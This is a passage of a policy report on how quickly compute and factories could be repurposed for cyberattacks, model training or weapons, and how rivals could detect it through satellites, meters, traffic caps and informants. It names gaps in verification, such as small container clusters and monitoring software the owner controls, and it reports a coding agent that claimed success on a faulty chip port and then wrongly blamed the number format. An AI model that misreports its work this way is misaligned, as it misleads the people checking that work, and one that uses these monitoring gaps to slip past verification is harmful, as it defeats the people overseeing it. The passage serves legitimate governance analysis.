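These estimates assume that the owner's chips can do any AI work. Many accelerators can do only some of it, and a rival might find those less threatening. What a chip can do depends on how much memory it has, how fast it can read that memory, which number formats it supports, how fast it can exchange data with other chips, and whether its owner can load new programs.

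The clearest difference between training and inference is how much memory they need. To run a model, a group of chips has to hold its weights, often at one byte per parameter. Training it in the standard way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store the latest corrections to each weight and running averages of earlier ones. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total, so it needs about half a terabyte to run and about eight terabytes to train. With 141 gigabytes of memory per GPU, running it takes at least 4 GPUs and training it at least 57, not counting working space.

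General-purpose GPUs and Google's TPUs can both train and run AI models. Their main physical limit is that one chip cannot hold a large model, so they depend on fast connections to neighbouring chips. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on hardware that includes Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Manufacturers also sell chips for particular jobs, but the labels can mislead. Huawei makes its Ascend 950 chip in two versions. It intends the 950PR for processing users' prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for generating text and for training. Each version is therefore meant for part of inference, and a buyer who chooses the 950DT to answer customers' questions also gets the version that Huawei recommends for training.

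Some designs are limited to inference. Google's first TPU, which entered service in 2015, multiplied 8-bit whole numbers. Training changes a model's weights by very small amounts, and numbers this coarse would round most of the changes to zero. The original chip from the American company Groq is limited by its memory. It has about 230 megabytes of very fast memory and no slower memory beside it. An owner would need about 2,200 of these chips to hold Beam at one byte per parameter, and about 35,000 to hold everything the standard training method requires. Neither limit stops a chip from running someone else's finished model, as long as the model fits and engineers can translate it into the chip's number format.

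A chip can also have one model fixed in its circuitry. In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas presented one that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The owner can make minor adjustments to the model but has to order different chips to run another one, so the conversion time is the time a factory takes to make them. Whether the chip is useful for attack depends on the model inside. Llama 3.1 8B is poor at hacking by current standards, but if a manufacturer built in a model that could break into networks, no later update could remove it.

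Bitcoin-mining chips are the most specialized and lack both the circuits and the memory to run an AI model. Their only offensive use is against bitcoin itself, where anyone who controls most of the computing power can reverse recent payments.

### The argument over Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the dispute over it tested the idea that specialisation makes chips safe to sell. American export rules limited a chip's calculating speed but not how fast it could read its memory. The H20 therefore does 16-bit arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory about a fifth faster.

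Slow arithmetic greatly slows training but has much less effect on text generation. When a GPU generates text, it has to read the relevant weights from memory for every new token and does little calculation with each weight, so memory speed limits how fast it can go. In training, the GPU processes many tokens together and uses each weight thousands of times after reading it, so the arithmetic takes most of the time.

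The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the United States should stop exporting the H20 chip. It calculated that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. When the American government wrote its export rules, inference played little part in developing the most advanced models. It has since become a way of producing training data and the main work in reinforcement learning, and finished models also give better answers when they can use more computing power to reason. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion.

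Reflection's later figures support the argument in the case of reinforcement learning. During that stage of Beam's training, the company used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for inference for every GPU used for training. Inference therefore took 80% to 84% of the GPUs, or about 8,400 to 8,900 of the 10,500 if the ratio held for the whole run. A company with plenty of H20s could use them for inference and would need chips with fast arithmetic only for the remaining fifth. An export ban that covers only chips with fast arithmetic still allows the sale of most of the hardware for this stage.

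The argument is weaker for pretraining, though the H20 can do that too. At 15% of the H100's speed, 10,000 H20s would need about 65 days for a run that takes 10,000 H100s about 10 days. An owner with almost seven times as many H20s could finish in the same 10 days, plus the time lost by spreading the work across more chips. The 1.3 million H20s on order had roughly the raw computing power of 195,000 H100s. IFP thought it likely that Tencent had already trained a large model on H20s. The rules also forbade using H20s in a supercomputer, and a cluster of more than about 2,700 would count as one. IFP calculated that Tencent's training run would have taken at least four months on any cluster small enough to comply.

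This kind of specialisation makes conversion slower or more expensive, but does not prevent it. It also does nothing to prevent cyberattacks, because the owner only has to run a finished model, and the H20 is the better chip for that.

Shortly after IFP published its argument, the American government told Nvidia that the exports would break the supercomputer rule. Beijing blocked imports of the H20 later that year, and by April 2026 Huawei's 950PR significantly outperformed it, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*. The 950PR still trailed Nvidia's H200. The H20 matters less now, but the argument applies to any chip that a government considers safe because it trains AI models slowly.

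### Moving a model to another family of chips

Software can tie a model to one make of chip. Most AI companies have built their systems on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the low-level routines written for it do not run on Huawei's chips. Engineers have to rewrite those routines and tune them for speed. If that took a year, a rival could give less weight to any chips that the owner's software could not yet run on.

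DeepSeek has shown that a capable company can remove this obstacle. In September 2025 it released an experimental model that supported Huawei's chips from the first day, as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers. DeepInfer supports both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December DeepSeek added the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. That system was already handling substantial customer traffic, with requests averaging about 98,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

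Switching to the Huawei chip reduces performance. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports DeepSeek's comparison of the chip with an unnamed competing product. The Huawei system took 277 milliseconds to begin an answer, against 205 for the competitor, and each chip brought in about 37% as much revenue per hour at the same prices. An owner would therefore need about 2.7 Huawei chips to replace one of the others. TecnoAndroid reports that the Huawei chip generates text at about 30% of the speed of Nvidia's GB200 and processes prompts at about a third of the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It expects the gap to matter more in pretraining, which depends mostly on arithmetic.

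Even so, Huawei did the whole pretraining run for a 505-billion-parameter model on its older Ascend 910B chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). The model has about as many total parameters as Beam.

DeepSeek's dates do not show how long a transfer takes, because its engineers were also doing other work while they built the Huawei version. A case involving the American chipmaker AMD gives a better idea. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the model ran well on Nvidia's GPUs almost at once. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that on AMD's MI355X it produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. AMD's engineers then replaced the slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the chip, and within a month the chip handled over 100 times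 as much text.

When engineers start after a model's release, moving it to another family of chips can take about a month. AMD already had a working software platform and a skilled team. An owner without them would need longer, unless AI can write the routines. Preparing the software in advance removes almost all of the delay. DeepSeek has published its code under a licence that lets anyone use it, so other owners of Huawei chips can skip much of the work. A rival estimating an owner's conversion time should therefore count all the owner's chips, adjusted for speed, not only those that run its models today.

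### What each type of chip leaves open

The table applies these limits to the two end points that depend directly on chips. It leaves out weapons production because accelerators alone are not enough to produce weapons.

| Type of chip | Main physical limit | Running a model for a cyberattack | Training a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General GPU or TPU | one chip cannot hold a large model | yes | yes |
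| GPU with slow arithmetic, such as the H20 | slow at pretraining | yes | yes, but pretraining needs almost seven times as many chips |
| Inference-only chip | too little memory or too coarse numbers for training | yes, if the model fits | only the rollouts |
| Chip with one model in its circuitry | cannot load another model | only if the built-in model is good enough | no, though it can generate training data |
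| Bitcoin mining chip | calculates a single function | no | no |

Specialisation gives the least protection against cyberattack, since most specialised chips can run a trained model. It protects better against training, provided the owner has no other chips. A company whose chips are all inference-only cannot pretrain a model on them, however many it buys. It would have to acquire general chips first, so the conversion time includes the wait for delivery.

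Few large owners are in that position, and for those with a mixture, specialised chips can shorten the conversion. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s busy serving customers and buys enough inference-only chips to take over that work. It can then move its customers to the new chips and put all 10,000 H100s on a training run without turning anyone away. Nothing about the purchase would suggest training, because the new chips cannot train a model.

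## Which steps outsiders can see, and how soon

Detection time, which the warning formula subtracts from conversion time, depends on which steps the owner still has to take. Moving H100s from customers to a training run changes nothing that a passer-by could notice, but adding a new hall, a power line or a set of machine tools involves builders, utilities and suppliers, and much of that work happens in the open.

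### Construction and power

Large AI data centres begin operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction starts, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the order in which the work appears from above: site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, and then cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution satellite images of a site are available roughly every three days, weather permitting. Someone already watching the site could therefore detect the start of clearing within a week.

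It is harder to know which site to watch, or what is being built there. A satellite image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, more than five months before the developer, Khazna, announced a 100-megawatt data centre there. Nothing in the image pointed to a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Builders usually install these late. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation, so an analyst who relies on images alone may not recognise a data centre until about five months before it starts operating.

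Paperwork can reveal the purpose sooner. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. The conversion at Denton appeared in a Texas building register in 2024, the year work was due to start. But local governments vary widely in how much they publish, and a state preparing for an attack could stop publishing altogether.

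Company announcements are less reliable. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures at its Ajman data centre were complete, although an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna first promised that the data centre would start operating by the third quarter of 2025, then later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. A rival who believed the first date would have expected the data centre at least 15 months too soon.

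Images can also reveal power equipment that the owner has not declared. The Federation of American Scientists reports that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis, where the permits covered 15. Power demand is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A grid company would know about a new customer of that size long before it switched anything on.

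This sign disappears when the owner reuses an old site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that a data centre planned at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on the grid, because the Foxconn factory there already has a substation. Keeping the old grid connection at Denton saved more time than any other shortcut there, but it also made the conversion harder to notice.

### Chips, tools and staff

Companies usually buy chips a few months before using them, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and deployment. The supply chain is narrow enough to watch because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. They think investigators could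 trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be 100 times the 10,000 H100s that could pretrain a model like Beam in ten days.

Outsiders can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Even at a site it has analysed thoroughly, Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses the chips or what share each user has.

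For factories, orders for special tooling should be among the first signs, because the line cannot run without it. Anyone who supplied steel or presses for the dies at Willow Run would have known that something large was coming. Large-scale hiring comes later. Employment at Willow Run peaked 27 months after the contract and ten months before output did. Even the first finished bomber appeared 22 months before output peaked. A rival can therefore miss several signs and still have time to react if it fears volume production, but not if it fears a single working prototype.

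Customers can also notice when an owner takes chips away from them, because answers slow down or usage limits tighten. But the owner can use idle capacity first, which Shi and colleagues put at 38% at most in the fleet they studied. If an owner of 10,000 H100s had that much to spare in usable blocks, it could put the equivalent of 3,800 on a training run without customers noticing. The run would take about 26 days, compared with ten on all 10,000.

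The table lists these signs in order. "Early" and "late" are relative to each conversion, so an early step in converting a factory may come years before the first weapon.

| Resource | Visible step | When it appears | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre | permits and land clearing | early: 1 to 3.6 years before operation | local officials, satellite analysts |
| New data centre | cooling units, generators, substation | late: roughly the last five months | satellite analysts |
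| Electricity | request for a grid connection | early, but absent if the site already has one | the grid company |
| Chips | purchase and delivery | about three months before use | suppliers, export officials |
| Running chips | change in power draw and network traffic | within minutes of a switch to training | anyone with meters on site |
| Running chips | slower service, tighter limits | only after the owner has used up idle capacity | customers |
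| Factory | orders for dies and machine tools | early: before the first product | toolmakers |
| Factory | mass hiring | in between: its peak came 10 months before peak output at Willow Run | job seekers, local press |
| Factory | finished weapons | late for a prototype, but 22 months before peak output at Willow Run | neighbours, satellite analysts |

### What satellites, inspectors, meters and informants can establish

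*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power. To learn reliably what the computers are calculating, they need the rival's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines verification methods in detail, but only for activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months.

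Outsiders can use satellite images without a site's permission, but only to detect large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That figure rests on one analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with the same kind of air conditioning as an ordinary commercial building. The thousand AI agents in the cyberattack example needed between 31 and about 310 chips, so they could run from a few such containers. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public research can, but no camera can identify a small cluster by its cooling if that cooling looks the same as an ordinary building's.

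Inspectors can count chips, check that none have left since the last visit, and look for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues also describe a way to check what the chips have been doing. The owner declares its training runs, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of them on a secure computer to see whether they get the claimed results. The inspectors then use sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the site has done. These measurements are imprecise, so they are much better suited to detecting a large undeclared training run than a cyberattack, which could be small enough to fall within the margin of error.

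On-site meters give the fastest results. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The auditor owns the probe, so the result does not depend on readings supplied by the chip's owner, but someone has to enter the building to attach it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, power meters and traffic monitors can measure how much energy and communication the chips use, but not the content of the computation.

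Of these sources, only informants can reveal a plan before the conversion starts. There may be many potential informants. Developers credited 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But attacking with a finished model takes far fewer people than training a new one, and a government can choose them for their loyalty. The number of people needed will fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

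Experts disagree about how soon the technical methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. When the UN board consulted experts about checks built into the hardware, their answers ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Anyone estimating detection time now should assume that rivals have satellites, informants and public records, and include meters only where an owner has agreed to them.

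### A test of network traffic

Machines that train a model together must keep combining their results, while copies of a finished model serve users separately and exchange almost no data. The traffic between machines should therefore show whether they are doing training or inference, even if nobody reads its content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this in July 2026 on two machines with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each.

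They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller version of Mixtral, across both machines. For comparison, they ran finished models (inference) that generated text, images and short videos. A program on each machine recorded the traffic, and they averaged the readings over five minutes. In their basic comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) between the machines and inference about 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s), a ratio of about 100,000 to one. The longer training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

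Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), which is a hundred times the inference average and a thousandth of the training average. As a hard limit, it would keep training runs like theirs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also suggest an alarm that goes off when more than 2 gigabytes pass between the machines within an hour. Training at 1 GB/s would set it off in two seconds, while text inference at 10 kB/s would take more than two days to send that much.

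Other kinds of inference come much closer to the limit. With one request every two seconds, image generation reached peaks of about 700 kB/s. A service that sustained that rate would stay under the cap but send 2.5 gigabytes in an hour, which would set off the alarm. Loading a model breaks the cap. The 70-billion-parameter model in the text test is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. The verifier would have to allow occasional bursts or send each new model through a server that both sides trust.

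The same ratio between training and inference probably holds at full scale, although a test on four GPUs cannot prove it. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate roughly 100 GB/s for training and 1 MB/s for inference. Their more exact inference figure, for a group of 72 GPUs, is 1.4 MB/s. That exceeds the cap they chose for the small test, so an inspector could not simply apply the same cap to a commercial data centre. The monitoring program also ran on the machines it was checking, so an owner who controlled those machines would also control the readings.

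Training methods that communicate less would weaken the signal, and the experiment did not cover reinforcement learning. The main limitation is that the method detects training and cannot show whether inference is hostile. A model that answers customers and one that breaks into their networks can produce the same small amount of data traffic. Only the loading of a different model might be noticeable, but operators do that routinely, and the model may already be in the machine's memory.

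These results allow a rough estimate of detection time for each of the three end points. The entries for observers outside the site are judgements, since no one has measured those detection times.

| End point | Conversion time | Detection with access to the site | Detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack campaign | minutes, if people have done the other preparations | not from power or traffic alone | often only after the first attacks |
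| Training a more capable model | weeks to months | minutes, if meters are in place | possibly not before the run ends |
| Volume production of weapons | under six months to several years | at the next inspection | weeks to months, through suppliers and staff |

Meters make the greatest difference to training. They could raise the warning time for a seven-week run from zero to almost seven weeks. Outsiders already have a fair chance of noticing weapons production in time, and meters would not help with a cyberattack.

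### Why most alarms would be false

Quick detection is of little use if the alarm usually turns out to be wrong. Suppose that owners make 1,000 innocent changes of use for every hostile one. Suppose also that a monitoring system catches 95% of the hostile changes and gives a false alarm for 1% of the innocent ones. For each hostile change, the system then produces 0.95 genuine alarms and 10 false ones on average:

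Share of alarms that are genuine = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

About one alarm in twelve is genuine. The figure of 1,000 innocent changes is invented, but a company that moves servers to training every night, as DeepSeek did, would reach it in less than three years.

Catching every hostile change would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 9.1%. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. A second check would help much more. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 90% of the changes that set off both alarms would be hostile. But requiring both alarms would catch only 90% of hostile changes, down from 95% with one check.

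In practice, it is hard to find two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. If the owner is training a model to translate novels, a power probe and a traffic monitor may both correctly detect training and so both raise a false alarm about an attack. The second check has to cover something different, such as what data the owner is using or what its engineers have been told to build. That again means relying on inspectors and informants, who are slower than meters.

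The search for hidden sites has the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with more than 0.1 megawatts. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would visit 100 to 300 innocent sites.

The estimate should account for the time it takes to investigate alarms. If meters flag a seven-week training run on its first day but investigators need three weeks to find out what it is for, the useful warning is four weeks. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. If doubts remain, stronger measures would follow, such as closer monitoring, a temporary halt to the cluster or partial penalties.

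### Warnings that nobody acts on

Governments have often had evidence that an attack was coming and failed to respond. The classic study is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Washington had sent its commanders in Hawaii a war warning ten days before the attack. Wohlstetter argued that the real signals were buried in noise, the many reports that pointed to other targets or to nothing. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack, when everyone knew which ones had mattered.

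The last signal shows how an innocent explanation can lead people to dismiss a good detector's warning. Less than an hour before the bombs fell, radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. For general-purpose resources, such an explanation is nearly always available. If someone reports that a rival has moved 10,000 chips to a training run, others will reply, correctly, that companies do this every week.

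False alarms make the next warning harder to believe. In the spring of 1973 Israel partly mobilised its forces because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again that autumn, under cover of an exercise, Israeli intelligence considered war unlikely until shortly before the attack. The government ordered full mobilisation only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

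The political scientist Richard Betts examined cases like these in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He found that in the best-known failures, the worst mistakes most often came from the leaders who received the intelligence and seldom from the people who collected it. He argued that reforms could not remove the problem, because making a warning system more sensitive also produces more false alarms. His argument suggests that detection time should run until someone with the power to respond believes the report, which may be long after an analyst files it.

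A government can respond before it is certain that an alarm is genuine, however. If one alarm in twelve is genuine, a response is worth making when its downsides are less than about a twelfth as large as the harm it would prevent if the alarm were genuine. Requesting an explanation or ordering that exposed networks be patched would easily meet that standard, but an air strike on a data centre probably would not. Governments that agree on such modest first steps in advance can start responding while they are still debating what the alarm means.

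## Whether AI can retool fast enough to remove the delay

Most of the conversion times given so far assume that people do the work at about their present pace. AI systems already write software for unfamiliar chips, and they may later plan factories and run robots. If they do, an estimate that is right today could be far too long within a year or two.

AI will not speed up every part of a conversion equally. Design settles what to build, planning arranges the parts and people, and software makes the machines do the new job. The rest is physical work, from pouring concrete to testing the first weapon. Suppose a 12-month conversion consists of 5 months of design and software, including the planning, followed by 7 months of physical work. If AI makes the first part twenty times as fast, the new total is

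5 / 20 + 7 = 7.25 months

Even if design and software took no time, the conversion would still take 7 months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It does not guarantee any delay when the whole job is software.

| Conversion (assumed figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months of design and software, 7 of physical work | 12 months | 7.25 months |
| The same, with physical work also twice as fast | 12 months | 3.75 months |
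| Two weeks, all software | 14 days | about 17 hours |

How much warning others lose depends on how they would have found out about the conversion. If satellites reveal the first conversion one month after physical work begins, others still get 6 months' warning, because the time AI saves comes before physical work begins. If an informant reveals it one month after design begins, the warning falls from 11 months to 6.25. An owner who orders equipment on the first day and does the design work while waiting needs 7 months with or without the AI speed-up.

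The factor of twenty is an assumption. The best evidence for or against it comes from chip software.

### AI that moves models between chips

Running a model on another family of chips requires new kernels, the low-level routines that each carry out one operation on one kind of chip. AMD's engineers needed about a month to get DeepSeek's V4 running well on the company's hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had done a similar job in about three days, with almost no human help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Anthropic estimated from experience with earlier chips that dozens of engineers would have needed six to 12 months, or 60 to 120 times as long.

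The comparison probably overstates how fast the AI is. The three days cover only one model's prompt processing, the step in which it reads its input before it starts to answer. Anthropic has not said whether the work included generating the answer, or how the speed compared with Nvidia's chips. But even if the complete job took ten times as long, it would take only a month and involve far fewer people who might talk about it.

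Meta, which runs Nvidia's chips, AMD's chips and its own, has automated the same kind of work for the models that rank its advertisements. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, and that Meta's AI system cuts this to hours. Meta tested the system on 160 operations on each of three kinds of chip, and all 480 kernels gave correct results. A single missing kernel can keep a whole model off a chip, so the time needed to move a model depends on the hardest kernel rather than the average one.

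A rival should not count on unfamiliar hardware to delay an owner for long. Huawei's chips should be harder for AI to program, because language models were trained on a great deal of code for Nvidia's CUDA and very little for Huawei's Ascend. *AgenticCANN* (2026) treats this shortage as the main obstacle and tries to overcome it by giving the AI technical knowledge about the chip as it works. *KernelEvolve* does the same for Meta's own chips, whose code was never in the training data. Huawei has also built an agent that writes kernels and moves them between GPUs and Huawei's kind of processor. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025) reports that the agent's kernels ran on average 1.46 times as fast as standard PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library.

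Claims about the speed of AI-written kernels need more caution. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* describes a stricter version of a popular test, with hidden inputs and a stronger baseline. The best model's average fell from 1.43 times the baseline speed to 0.88 times. The models could not run and revise their code, which a working agent would do. A kernel that is 12% slower hardly delays a conversion, since the owner can use a few more chips, but a kernel that gives wrong answers is much worse.

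### Errors that nobody notices

*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) is the most careful test of whether software still works after being moved to different chips. Anthropic's Claude Code moved ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs, and eight preserved the result that mattered. The median project took the agent 1.88 hours, not counting time spent waiting for people or machines, and cost less than $10 in AI fees. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project.

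Success came only after many failures. Of 70 attempts to run the projects, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. Some programs ran tens of times too slowly. Others finished normally but calculated something different from the original.

One project, which trains a small language model, reached 86.54% accuracy on a single TPU chip, compared with 86.53% on the GPU. When the agent spread the same training over four chips, accuracy fell to 84.89%, worse than the older method the project was meant to improve on. The original program averaged the corrections to the model over 32 examples and then limited the size of the result. On four chips, each chip applied the limit to its own eight examples before the averaging. The agent reported success, and when asked later about the lower accuracy, it blamed the TPU's number format, although the single chip had used the same format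 with no drop in accuracy.

An owner in a hurry could therefore have the new code within hours and still not know whether to trust it. This is a small problem for running a finished model, because the owner can give the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers in minutes. A training run is riskier, because a small error can go unnoticed for weeks. If the owner of a seven-week run discovers at the end that the corrections were wrong, the run has to be repeated and the conversion takes 14 weeks. The projects that Sun and colleagues chose were also small enough to fit on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and large runs have many more chances for errors like the four-chip one.

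Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference before it reported production training on them at scale. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's account of the training work, calls distributed training a far greater challenge and recommends changing the model to suit the chip instead of carrying it over directly. Meta now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD chips, so the difficulty delayed the move but did not prevent it.

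### How OpenAI's 25% fits with Anthropic's three days

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest much slower progress. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. The last category is the closest to moving a model between chips.

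Suppose agents finish a quarter of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes three quarters as long, a speed-up of 1.33 times instead of 20, and the 12-month conversion falls to 10.75 months instead of 7.25. By the same reasoning, agents must do at least 95% of the work to speed it up twentyfold.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because people also work faster with agents on tasks that agents cannot finish alone. The two companies' results are also hard to compare. OpenAI counted everyday assignments, many of them presumably vague or tied up with other people's code, while Anthropic reported one success on a job with an unusually clear goal, since a new kernel has to give the same output as the old one. When a test can check the answer, an agent can keep trying. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success and the attempts were independent, eight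 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The real chance is lower because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Someone also first needs a test that catches the error, as the four-chip case shows.

A twentyfold speed-up is therefore believable for moving a finished model to new chips, but unproven for most other software. The figures are changing quickly. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of this rise may reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

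There is less evidence on design and planning. Infobae reports that the OpenAI researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's programming agent. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 58% of analytical tasks but still struggle to plan experiments. Nobody has published similar figures for designing dies or laying out a production line. A design error in either can be more expensive than a faulty kernel, because it may not appear until a press stamps the first part.

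### Robots, deliveries and concrete

AI would also need robots that can do the physical work of retooling. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and packing parts is easier than installing a press or wiring a substation. With a 96% chance of success at each step, a robot would finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 44% of the time. It would need to notice and correct its own errors, or have people nearby who could.

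Robots that can handle many parts could shorten a conversion even if they never helped to refit a plant. A conventional line needs new fixtures and specially trained workers for each product, while these robots need mainly new software. A factory full of them would be closer to a data centre in how easily its owner could repurpose it, although the dies and furnaces would still have to change.

Some researchers expect much more. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI directing human workers could multiply physical output tenfold within a few years. It argues that robot factories could then build copies of themselves about once a year using today's physical technology, and that later ones could do so faster. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligent AI systems convert existing factories to make robots,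 in special zones where ordinary regulations do not slow them down. The scenario supports its fast growth rates by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

A conversion seldom requires an economy to double, so it could be quick even with a doubling time of one year. A robot industry growing steadily at that rate could add 10% to its equipment in about 50 days if all its output went to one purpose. A state with such an industry could produce the machines for a new weapons line in weeks. But it would first have to build that industry, which would give rivals years to notice.

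The car factory comparison also leaves out most of the supply chain. A car factory assembles parts from other plants, which in turn rely on others for their steel, copper and plastic. Transformers, for which Core Scientific already faced long waits, need a special electrical steel that few mills make. Bad weather can delay construction, as it did at Denton, and concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however good the planning is.

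These objections are strong for a company but less so for a government. Most of the wait for a transformer is time in a queue, and a state preparing for war can go to the front or take transformers from somebody else without AI. AI could help by finding designs that avoid scarce parts, much as Anduril's engineers chose aluminium over titanium. Halving the physical work in this way seems possible and would reduce the 12-month conversion to 3.75 months. No method demonstrated so far would speed up building work twentyfold.

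### A delay that shrinks while nobody cheats

A conversion time can also fall because the owner has more chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how this would affect an agreement between two countries to pause the development of more capable AI. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it later restarted in secret.

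The follower's monthly progress comes from two sources:

Progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's more advanced work. It shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part mainly through its own research. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. The follower's own research therefore starts twice as fast if it cheats after a year of the pause, and four times as fast after two years. It also speeds up as the follower's models improve. The gap is the same whenever the follower cheats, but the later it cheats, the less time it takes to close the gap.

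| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
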